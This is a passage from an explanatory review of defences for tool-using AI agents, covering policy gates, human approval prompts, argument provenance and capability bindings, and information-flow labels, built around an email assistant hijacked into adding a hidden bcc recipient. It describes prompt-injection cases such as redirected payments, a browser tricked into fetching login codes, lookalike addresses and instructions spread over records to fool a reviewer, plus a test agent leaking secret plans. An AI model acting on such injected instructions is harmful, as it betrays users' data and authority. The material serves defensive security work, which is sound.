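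The software finds these defects by comparing the names in a rule with the tools' definitions and two small tables. It can't detect whether a rule has the same meaning as the written policy, so Yu and colleagues also replay the rules over recordings of an unprotected agent and look for rules that would have blocked a lot of successful work. One telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model had turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, and the replay showed that the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

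Even with both checks, two individually sound rules can block each other's tools and leave the agent stuck. People must also prepare the two tables and the list of conditions that rules may use, which included 34 conditions across three simulated businesses. The gate cut the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent, partly by making the agent act much less often.

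### Three deployed systems

Amazon's version became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its policies use Cedar, an open-source language in which each rule permits or forbids an action by a given user on a given resource, under stated conditions. One of AWS's examples lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds only below $500. If one rule permits a call and another forbids it, the call is blocked, regardless of the rules' order. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now also covers conditions based on what happened earlier in the same session.

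Microsoft (2026) announced its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April. Teams can adopt it piece by piece, starting with only the policy engine. They can write rules in Cedar or two other formats, and the toolkit allows each call, denies it or requires approval. Its audit log is hash-chained, like AEGIS's. Microsoft cautions that the toolkit doesn't verify whether an allowed action succeeded in the outside world.

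The outcome of a check depends on the order in which rules are evaluated. For Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for looking after cloud systems, Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* gives the order as deny, allow, ask. The agent also has two run modes, Review and Autonomous, and stops for approvals only in Review.

| Rules that match the call | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deny, with or without others | Blocked | Blocked |
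| Allow and ask | Runs at once | Runs at once |
| Ask only | Waits for a person | Approved automatically |
| None | Runs, unless the tool itself requires approval | Runs |

Suppose an administrator of a similar system for email wrote the rule "ask before `send_mail`", expecting a person to check every outgoing message. Any user could cancel the question for a single conversation by adding an allow rule, and in Autonomous mode nobody would see the question even without one. In either case, the hijacked copy of the notes would go out despite the administrator's rule. Only a deny rule would stop it, but that would also block Dana's message. Azure's rules couldn't separate the two messages by recipient because they can match arguments only for tools that execute commands.

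Administrators can write hooks, which are small programs that examine a call before the rules apply. A hook that returns "allow" overrides every rule below it, including a global denial, and the system logs each override. Because a hook can read a call's arguments, it could enforce the email policy, but a mistake in it would undo the protection of all the other rules.

### Asking a person

AWS recommends that a person review calls that change something, such as outbound emails and payments, before they run. Review helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

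Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This figure alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

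Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at their jobs. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so fatigue would explain the decline and low stakes don't.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 incident reports and found that 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these, the calls had been approved automatically, in some cases because users had switched off all prompts to avoid hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

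A common proposal is to ask people only about consequential calls. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and contrasts a system that asks five questions a day with one that asks five hundred. The argument is plausible but rests on modelling, not on a study of people. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones concerned consequential calls.

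Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt this reply. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only ten actions a model had picked out, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

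| | Every action | Model picks | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people with their own rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, then approved most of the requests. Fewer and more consequential prompts did not make people more careful. But eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so the benefit of fewer prompts may appear only over a longer day. The excessive actions were also not attacks, and people may have welcomed some of them. For example, all 31 people in the third group who were asked if the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight agreed.

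A prompt's content probably matters as much as how often it appears. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask little more than "Allow this action?", so the user has to guess what they are approving. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that prompts distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and make clear whether an action can be undone. For the message copied to Lee, a useful prompt would name Lee as someone the user hadn't mentioned and state that a sent email can't be recalled. Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, as a "don't ask again" button does, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

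As an alternative, Anthropic lets another model review each call. Its auto mode, the default for most individual and team users since August 2026, blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers but missed 116. Because the reviewer is a model, nobody can verify it the way they could verify a short list of rules. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

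### Writing and maintaining the rules

Under default deny, an agent can't use a new tool until someone writes a rule for it. That person has to decide which arguments are acceptable and review the decision when the tool changes. This is a small amount of work for each tool, but it adds up quickly. Yan collected 538 tools from only 36 MCP servers, about 15 per server.

People tend to write broad rules for themselves. By June 2026, almost half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly anything. Auto mode ignores permissions that broad.

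AWS's service helps organisations by turning plain English into Cedar and checking the result for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. As with NOMOS, these checks can't establish that a rule expresses what its author wanted. AWS therefore also offers a mode that logs what the policy would have decided on real traffic without blocking anything, so organisations can find mistakes before they interrupt anyone's work.

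Strict rules can easily stop an agent from being useful. When Sigdel and Baral replayed simulated tasks under five increasingly strict policies, the share completed fell from 36 per cent with no rules to 7 per cent with the strictest. Yu and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale when their first policy for a banking assistant required a separate confirmation before a payment. Each test task contained only one instruction, so there was no way to give that confirmation, and they rewrote the policy to accept the account holder's original request instead.

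AWS recommends reviewing a policy every quarter and removing permissions that are no longer used, so that the policy doesn't grow too broad.

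## Whether an argument carries the user's authority

The email policy relied on someone to have already added Dana's address to the set of authorised recipients. Without that person, software has to work out from each request which values the user authorised, then check every proposed call against them.

### The right tool with the wrong recipient

Within-tool hijacking, such as adding the stranger to `bcc`, gets past a list of permitted tools because it changes only an argument.

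Li and colleagues counted such attacks in AgentDojo. They paired each user task with each planted attack from the same setting and compared the tool calls that the two required. In 524 of the 629 pairs, the attack needed a tool that the task didn't. In 85, it needed only the task's own tools, with a different recipient, file path or other sensitive argument. The remaining 20 had no malicious call to compare. Banking had the largest share of within-tool attacks, 42 of its 144 pairs, because the same tool can pay the right account or the wrong one. Even a tool list that exactly matched each task would therefore miss all 85. These counts depend on which attacks the benchmark's designers wrote, and attackers who expect a tool list have good reason to choose within-tool attacks more often.

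A check that considers the whole call but makes only one judgement about its sources also fails. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, prove that a "flat" monitor cannot enforce this. Such a monitor gives each tool one label, high or low, and blocks a call if the tool's label is high and any argument comes from a source below a set level of trust. The proof needs only two calls:

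| Call | Source of the recipient | Source of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The user | The web page |
| Hijacked | The web page | The web page |

Both calls contain an argument from the page. If the label is high, the monitor blocks both and the user's task fails. If it is low, the monitor allows both and the attack succeeds.

Fan and colleagues' own system, PACT, gives each argument a role and each role a minimum level of trust. It ranks sources from trusted constants at the top through the user and ordinary tool output to external content at the bottom. If *τ*(*vᵢ*) is the trust in the source of value *vᵢ*, and *mᵢ* is the minimum for that argument's role, one condition for the call to run is

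*τ*(*vᵢ*) ≥ *mᵢ* for every argument *i*

Arguments such as recipients, web addresses and commands are called authority-bearing because they determine what the agent does with the user's authority and to whom. A recipient must come from the user or a more trusted source, while the body of a message may come from anywhere. A value with several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one.

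### Finding where a value came from

These checks depend on provenance, the record of where a value came from. Older security tools attach a label to a piece of data and carry it through every operation on that data. *PACE* (2026) points out that this method fails for agents because they pass data through steps the software can't trace. The model is one such step, since it reads the whole context and writes new text with no record of which input words led to which output words.

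Many systems therefore look for the source of the finished argument. In the prompt that ToolFence uses to review individual calls, a value is marked "user" if it occurs word for word in the request, "tool" if it was copied from a tool's output, and "model" if it occurs in neither. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) first converts look-alike letters and removes invisible characters, so that a disguised address still matches its source.

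To identify an argument's source, PACT uses exact matches where it can, then rules of thumb, then a language model for the remaining cases. On 20 real MCP tools, it identified the source correctly only 77.4 per cent of the time. When the source is unclear, it defaults to the less trusted one, so some of its errors would only cause unnecessary refusals.

### How ToolFence turns a request into permissions

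ToolFence prepares its permissions before the agent reads anything from outside. One model call classifies the tools by effect, such as reading, communication or payment, and marks their sensitive arguments. A second call uses this classification and the user's request to draft the smallest set of permissions sufficient for the task.

Both calls use tool definitions that the system's operator controls. The agent uses a separate catalogue, which may contain descriptions from outside servers. A malicious description can influence what the agent proposes, but the model that drafts the permissions never receives it.

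Li and colleagues call each permission a capability. Like Hardy's capabilities, it ties the right to act to a particular object. In symbols, a permission is

*γ* = (tool, *op*, *ef*, *r*, *E*, *κ*, {*pⱼ* ↦ *βⱼ*})

Here *op* is the operation, *ef* its effect, *r* states whether the permission is reusable, *E* lists the evidence it depends on, and *κ* is the number of times the agent may use it. Each argument *pⱼ* has a binding *βⱼ*, which limits the values it can take:

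| Binding | Values the argument may take | Example from the email task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Exactly the value in the request, or in a trusted record chosen before the task starts | Dana's address |
| Derived | A value that a named tool returned during this session | The identifier of the message to open |
| Free | Anything the agent chooses | The subject line |

The drafting model must cite the words in the request that justify any permission to change something, and ordinary software checks that those words are there. The software also replaces the model's description of each tool's effect with the one from the trusted classification. The model is also told that a request to book a flight doesn't authorise a hotel reservation.

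The request for the notes includes Dana's name but not an address, so the fixed value has to come from a trusted record such as the user's address book. IntentFlow, a system by Ameur and colleagues, uses a hand-prepared directory of 15 entries and 77 aliases to convert a phrase like "my manager" into a particular address. If it can't resolve a name and the request doesn't contain the address, its strict version blocks the call and another version asks the user.

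### The condition for allowing a call

Li and colleagues model the task as a Petri net, a diagram in which an event can happen only when the right tokens are in place. In their software, the diagram corresponds to a ledger whose state at step *t* has three parts:

*μ*ₜ = (*s*ₜ, *Γ*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

The stage of the task is *s*ₜ, the permissions and their remaining uses are *Γ*ₜ, and the data that tools have returned is *D*ₜ. When the agent proposes a call *c*, a fixed program with no language model in it looks for a permission *γ* in *Γ*ₜ that satisfies

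StageOK(*s*ₜ, *γ*) ∧ ToolEffectOK(*c*, *γ*) ∧ BindOK(args(*c*), *γ*, *D*ₜ) ∧ *κ*ᶠʳᵉᵉ > 0

The task must have reached the stage at which the permission applies, the tool and its effect must match those in the permission, every argument must satisfy its binding, and at least one use must remain. The limit on uses does not apply to reading or to reusable permissions.

The program checks the condition and reserves a use in a single step, so two simultaneous calls can't both take the last one. If the tool confirms success, the program deducts the use and moves the task to its next stage. If the call definitely didn't run, it makes the use available again. It keeps the use reserved while the outcome is unknown, which prevents a second payment when a connection fails halfway through the first.

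In the paper's example, the user has authorised one payment of $100 to BillPay. An attacker's text in a tool result proposes paying Mallory instead. Suppose the agent proposes three payments in this order:

| Proposed call | Stage | Tool and effect | Arguments | Uses left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_money(Mallory, 100)` | Correct | Match | Wrong recipient | 1 | Refuse |
| `send_money(BillPay, 100)` | Correct | Match | Match | 1 | Allow |
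| `send_money(BillPay, 100)` | Already paid | Match | Match | 0 | Refuse |

Refusing Mallory doesn't use up the permission, so the agent can still pay the bill. The last call has the right arguments, but it would pay the bill twice.

The user could instead ask the agent to pay whoever a particular bill file names. The recipient's binding would then be derived. The program would accept a BillPay call if the tool that read the file had returned the recipient's name, and would refuse a name that appeared only in another tool's output. Every payment would fail until the agent had read the file.

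For the notes, the permission to send might look like this:

```
tool      send_mail    (effect: communication)
stage     after the notes have been read
to        fixed        dana@example.com
bcc       fixed        empty
subject   free
body      free
uses      1
```

Other permissions would cover the search and the opening of messages. When the assistant proposes the hijacked copy, the stage, tool and effect are all correct and the permission has one use left. The check fails only at `bcc`, which must be empty but contains the stranger's address. The assistant receives the refusal and can propose the message again without the extra recipient. The call would also fail if the permission omitted `bcc`, because a permission must cover every argument in a call.

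The bindings account for most of the protection against attacks. When Li and colleagues removed them in one test, the attack success rate rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent.

### Adding a permission during the task

The first draft can leave out something necessary. Suppose a user asks for a reply to an email with a certain file from a cloud drive attached, and the draft covers the reply but not the search of the drive. ToolFence handles the missing step as follows:

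1. The program refuses the search and records it as a pending proposal, with its arguments and the current stage.
2. An isolated reviewer, usually a separate language model, considers the proposal. The published prompt gives it the user's request, the tool's trusted description and effect, and the kind of source each argument must come from. The description of the arguments leaves out their actual values. The reviewer must refuse if the step serves a goal the user didn't set, or if the agent made up a sensitive value.
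3. If the reviewer approves, the program adds a permission for this task, with its own limit on uses.
4. The agent proposes the search again, and the program checks it against the full condition.

Tool output can't add a permission by itself because the program stores that output in *D*ₜ, and only the initial setup or an approved proposal can write to *Γ*ₜ. An email can supply a value for a derived binding. It can also lead the agent to propose something new, but the proposal changes nothing until the reviewer approves it. If an email claims the user has already approved a second recipient, the program treats the claim as data, so it doesn't authorize that recipient.

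This rules out the direct route, but an attacker can still try to make the reviewer approve something it shouldn't. Li and colleagues found that instructions spread over several records could make a malicious action look like a necessary step, and that the reviewer might then approve an overly broad permission. ToolFence also stores the general form of approved permissions, without their values, to avoid repeating reviews in later sessions. A mistaken approval could therefore affect more than one task, although the values in each new session must still satisfy the bindings.

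### A correct record of a bad source

An argument's value can be wrong even when its provenance is accurate. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address. The directory is a trusted source and there is no attack, but the summary goes to people the user never mentioned. Outdated directories and old email threads can cause the same mistake, and an insider can cause it deliberately.

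IntentFlow therefore requires two things of a value *v* for an argument *a*, given the user's intent *I* and the provenance policy *P*:

IntentAuthorizes(*v*, *a*, *I*) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(*v*, role(*a*), *P*)

Ameur and colleagues tested this on 50 cases in which a trusted source supplied the wrong value. A check of provenance alone blocked none of them. IntentFlow blocked all 50, as did a simpler check that required every value to appear word for word in the request. But the simpler check also refused 16 of 50 legitimate tasks in which the user had referred to a person or server by another name. IntentFlow completed all 50 because its directories contained those names.

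The researchers supplied the correct intent for every case, so these results show only how much it helps to compare an argument with the request when the software already knows what the user meant. In another test, GPT-4o mini extracted the intent from 400 requests and no decision changed, but the researchers caution that those requests were too easy to show whether extraction is accurate.

ToolFence would refuse the legal team's address if the permission fixed the manager's address in advance. If the permission only required an address from the directory, ToolFence would accept either the manager's or the legal team's. A derived binding is therefore only as trustworthy as its source, and a mailbox is a poor source because anyone can add to it. `read_mail` opens both Dana's messages and the stranger's, so a permission to use any address that `read_mail` returned would include the stranger's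 address. The binding would have to specify the message as well as the tool.

Even the right kind of message can contain a false address. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tests an attack that replaces the real recipient's address with a lookalike, such as one at a misspelled version of the company's domain. Any assistant that has to search old messages for Dana's address faces this danger. Similarly, if someone sends the user a forged bill and the user asks the agent to pay it, the forger's account satisfies the derived binding. A careful person might notice the forgery, but the program checks only that the account number came from the bill.

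An untrusted address can also come to look safer during a task. Suppose the stranger's email asks for a copy to go to a certain address, and a later mailbox search returns the same address in an ordinary result. Software that checks only the latest source would now trust the address more. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents a system called SARA that prevents this. If outside content proposes a value for a particular argument, SARA keeps a record of that for the rest of the task. Finding the value again elsewhere doesn't authorise it, although the user's own request can.

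All these systems fail if the request itself contains the attacker's value, as it could in Greshake and colleagues' example of pasted text. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, ToolFence wrongly accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised proposals. All five came from one task where the request gave the attacker's account as that of the user's "new landlord". Li and colleagues treat this as a limit of provenance checks in general.

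One published mail tool takes a simpler approach that doesn't use a model or interpret the request. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a server that records where each address appeared. The assistant can write to an address from a message's From, To, Cc or Reply-To line. The server refuses an address that has appeared only in message text or attachments, whatever the assistant says. A user who wants to write to such an address has to add it to a settings file that the assistant can't access.

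This rule blocks the common attack in which an email contains instructions to forward something to an address in its text. It also blocks a legitimate request to write to the contact address in an attached flyer, until the user edits the settings. But the rule is the same for every task. Anyone who has written to the user counts as a correspondent, including the stranger, so the rule allows many more recipients than the one the user named.

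### When the task depends on someone else's instructions

An agent that ignored every instruction the user didn't write would be safer but couldn't finish some ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to fetch it and enter it on a confirmation page, so the agent has to follow the site's instructions to finish logging in.

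ToolFence checks whether each step falls within the permissions derived from the request. For the login, the request would fix the site and the email would supply the code, so the email couldn't determine where the agent entered it. In a related example from the paper, a code for one order can't confirm another, because the permission is tied to the order's number.

The same actions can be an attack when the user has asked for something else. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* reports a demonstration against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but hidden instructions in a comment directed the browser to start logging in to the user's Perplexity account, which triggered a one-time code, and then to open Gmail. A request for a summary justifies neither step. But a filter that looked for instructions about login codes would have trouble telling this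 attack from the legitimate login.

Most tests include few such tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks required an agent to change its plan in response to new information. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and include at least one helpful instruction from a third party, often a login code. With GPT-4o and no attack under way, an undefended agent completed 53 per cent of them, while an agent using Progent completed 7 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to Progent, which struggles to assign the right permissions when there are many tools and accumulates errors until it blocks almost everything useful. The agent completed none of the tasks with CaMeL, which settles on a program based on the user's request before reading outside content, or with one filter that scans for injected instructions.

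The agents in these tests were told not to ask the user for confirmation, so the same defences might do better with a person available. The models are also old. Still, the results show that good performance on AgentDojo doesn't guarantee that a defence can handle a login code. Li, Cao and Xiao use this case to motivate ToolFence, but they didn't test ToolFence on AgentDyn, so they support their solution only with an argument about its design.

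SARA provides some direct evidence that the approach can work. It lets outside content fill in details of a task the user has authorised, such as a file's identifier, but doesn't let that content add a recipient or a new effect. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini, SARA cut the attack success rate from 16.07 to 0.17 per cent. Under attack, the agent completed at least as many tasks with SARA as without it.

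Sometimes the user leaves the decision to someone else. In one AgentDyn example, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email about a code repository. If those instructions include inviting a new collaborator, the user has authorised the invitation in a general sense without knowing who will be invited. SARA excludes requests to carry out arbitrary outside instructions, because the user has then given the outside content its own authority. Progent would ask for approval, as in the example of Alice's email.

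Delegation is especially dangerous when the user has already been deceived. In a test from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the user has received a phishing email saying that their account is frozen, and asks the agent to follow the email's steps using a recovery phrase saved on the computer. Because the user authorised both following the email and using the recovery phrase, comparing the agent's calls with the request wouldn't reveal the fraud. It has to be caught some other way, such as by the agent's model, a warning about the website, or a person who looks more closely.

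### Mistakes in the permissions

ToolFence's final check is a fixed program, but language models draft the permissions and usually review additions to them. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini for both. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the program would still enforce any wrong permission.

A permission that is too narrow causes a refusal, which the reviewer can correct, but one that is too broad may go unnoticed. The requirement to point to words in the request catches a permission with no basis at all. It can miss one that is too broad, because the model can point to "send the notes" even if it has mistakenly allowed any recipient.

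Classifying the arguments is a particular weak point. If the model marked `bcc` as free, the program would accept any address there. Ameur and colleagues tried to infer which of 150 arguments from six outside connectors carried the user's authority, and missed 25.9 per cent of those that did. PACT assigned the correct role 87.1 per cent of the time on its 20 MCP tools. These error rates are too high for software to classify an unfamiliar tool without supervision. For a widely used mail tool, a person could check the classification once and everyone could reuse it.

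Asking the user can resolve some doubtful cases. In a test of requests to servers, IntentFlow's strict version ran only 14 of 30 legitimate requests because it couldn't confirm where the others were going. When it asked a simulated user instead, 28 ran, and it still stopped all 30 attacks. But the simulated user always answered correctly, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved many actions they hadn't asked for.

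Even correct permissions leave the free arguments unprotected. In IntentFlow's main test, none of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded, but 24 of the 32 attacks on content did, including all eight on email subjects. PACT's guarantee also doesn't cover harmful content in permitted fields. So a stranger who can't add a recipient to the email may still be able to change what Dana reads.

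## Permitted calls that do harm in combination

A rule on recipients doesn't stop the assistant from opening a confidential contract and pasting it into the message to Dana. The policy permits each call, but together they leak the contract. In the second call, the contract is just text in `body`, and a rule that checks one call at a time has no record of where that text came from or who may read it.

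This gap is older than AI agents. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) pointed out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access control determines who may open a file but does not directly enforce rules about where its contents go afterwards. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* of an email that is safe to send if its body depends only on a public document, but unsafe if it depends on both a sensitive file and an untrusted document.

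### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination that lets an outsider cause such leaks: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. An email assistant gets the first two from the same tool, since a mailbox holds the user's private messages and anyone can send mail to it. Besides `send_mail`, a tool that loads an image or opens a web address can provide the third, because the request itself can carry data out.

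Recent models are still vulnerable. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked agents built on five of them, and 10.7 to 29.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. One goal of the attacks was to make the agent email out a summary of the inbox.

Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. For an email assistant, that means giving up one of the three for the length of a task:

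| Removed | What the assistant can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Send a message the user dictates | Finding the notes |
| Untrusted content | Send notes from a folder that only the user can write to | Searching or reading ordinary mail |
| Outward communication | Find the notes and draft the message | Sending it |

For Friday's notes, the last option is the least inconvenient because the user only has to press "send", although a user who doesn't check the draft would send the hidden copy too. But an assistant meant to answer routine mail overnight would be useless if it couldn't send. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes work by eleven researchers who accept such limits. Their designs deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks in return for more security.

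A less drastic approach lets the assistant keep all three abilities but limits how it combines them. The software might block it from sending mail once it has opened a stranger's message, or let it send only what the recipient is entitled to read. Either way, the software has to track what the assistant has read.

### Labels on data

Information-flow control does this tracking. Software labels each piece of data when it enters the system, passes the label on to anything computed from that data, and checks the label before the data leaves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft agent built on this method. Each FIDES label has an integrity part, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which can be the set of people who may read the data.

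If *z* is computed from *x* and *y*, it is trusted only if both of them are, and only people who may read both may read it:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Because software can't trace which inputs shaped a model's output, the output normally has to inherit the labels of everything in the context. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls more precise tracking an open challenge.

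Suppose the company trusts text written by its own staff. It lets Lee, Dana and the user read Friday's notes, but only Lee and the user may read the contract. An email's readers are its sender and recipients, as Costa and colleagues suggest. The label on the assistant's context changes as it reads:

| The assistant has read | Integrity | Who may receive text based on it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
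| The request and the notes | Trusted | The user, Lee, Dana |
| The request, the notes and the contract | Trusted | The user, Lee |
| All of these and the stranger's email | Untrusted | The user |

Before `send_mail` runs, the software can apply two tests. The confidentiality test is

to ∪ bcc ⊆ readers(data being sent)

The integrity test requires that the model chose the call, and any sensitive arguments, in a trusted context. If the assistant has read only the request and the notes, its message to Dana passes both the integrity and confidentiality tests. If it has also opened the contract, the message fails the confidentiality test, because Dana isn't allowed to read the contract. The hijacked copy to the stranger fails both tests.

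Designers can choose which tests to require. With the confidentiality test alone, a stranger's email could still trigger an unwanted message, but only to people entitled to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a message if it passes that test or if the assistant has read nothing untrusted. In the second case, the user can deliberately send Dana the contract, but the assistant could also send it by mistake. Requiring both tests would prevent the mistake but also block the deliberate message.

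Neither test covers what outsiders can infer from the assistant's behaviour. If it writes to a supplier only when the contract contains a certain clause, the supplier can infer from receiving a message that the clause is there. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out almost any call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read a secret. Under the stricter rule in *SPA* (2026), an action that depends on a condition inherits the label of the data in that condition. The tests also don't protect against a false mail server, and neither do checks on arguments.

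### CaMeL: planning before reading

In the last row of the table, the stranger's email restricts the context so much that the assistant can't even send Dana the notes. One solution is to keep the email away from the model that decides what to do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

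Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds a way to track the data that passes between them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as an email address.
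4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy uses the arguments and their tags to allow or refuse it.

For Friday's notes, the plan might look like this, with `ask_reader` standing for a question to the quarantined model:

```python
message = read_mail(search_mail("Friday meeting notes"))
address = ask_reader("Find Dana's address", message)
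notes   = ask_reader("Extract the meeting notes", message)
send_mail(to=address, bcc="",
          subject="Friday's meeting notes", body=notes)
```

The plan fixes `bcc` as empty and never opens the contract, so an email cannot add a hidden recipient or a search for other documents. But if the search returns the stranger's message, the quarantined model might return the stranger's address as Dana's. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges that the original two-model design had this flaw. In CaMeL, tags record that the address came from an email, so a policy can require a known, trusted recipient and ask the user about any other. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but Li and colleagues use that word differently.

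The stranger can still affect values that the policy leaves open, as with ToolFence's free arguments. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. CaMeL's designers also concede that users have to write and maintain its policies.

### Policies that remember the session

CaMeL's policies evaluate each call by its arguments and their tags. Nikolaou and colleagues note that this makes it hard to express requirements about a whole task, such as a rule that the agent must close every incident ticket it opens. Their extension checks the plan against such requirements before any tool runs. If the plan fails, the privileged model receives an example of what would go wrong and can repair the plan.

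Palumbo and colleagues take a different approach with FORGE, which leaves the agent as it is and keeps a history of its session. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. One of its rules closely matches the lethal trifecta. It refuses an action *a* if

ExternalSend(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*) ∧ HasSecret(*a*)

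An action is tainted if untrusted input may have influenced it, however many steps earlier. FORGE traces sensitive data the same way. If the email assistant has opened both the stranger's message and the contract, this rule blocks every email to an outside address. It would still let the assistant send the contract to Dana, who works at the company. Preventing that would require a rule about who may read the contract.

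In a small test, an agent sent secret plans to an attacker in all five trials when its only safeguard was a written instruction not to leak data. With the access rule in place, it leaked nothing and completed all five harmless tasks. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, so newer models might resist the attack without the rule.

A history can also show whether a required step has taken place. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to stop a coding agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. CaMeL's policies don't naturally express such an ordering, but CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner. An agent under FORGE still reads that text and may try to follow instructions in it. FORGE also has to treat each model response as dependent on everything in its history, while CaMeL can track individual values through its program. *APPA* (2026) combines labels with a log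 of past events.

Like any enforcement point, FORGE must intercept every relevant action, but it also needs a graph that includes every relevant influence. FORGE can fail to stop a leak if an arrow is missing from the graph, though extra arrows may make it block harmless actions.

### Labels that spread too far

Both labels and histories tend to become more restrictive as a session goes on. Under a rule Clark Weissman introduced in 1969, when a user opened a file, the computer raised its label to the highest level among the files open at the time. Someone who opened a dictionary file to check a spelling while writing a secret report made the dictionary secret. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this spread label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

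Costa and colleagues measured its cost on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by hiding data from the model. If a tool result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the restricted parts and gives the model only their names. The email assistant could see a placeholder for the body of the stranger's message, so its context would stay trusted and it could still write to Dana. Both FIDES and CaMeL can pass hidden text to a quarantined model, but FIDES plans one step at a time and can also read the text directly. Doing so makes the context's label stricter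 from then on.

FIDES did poorly on travel tasks partly because GPT-4o had trouble using the placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, it completed 68 per cent of them. Better models should therefore fail fewer tasks for this reason, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

Dividing the work among several agents can also slow the spread of sensitive labels. In a simulation that used no language models, Gregory and colleagues found that these labels spread less when agents could communicate directly and when only certain agents handled sensitive tools. Adding agents also helped, but in some layouts the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Even the best layout didn't prevent label creep, so they conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

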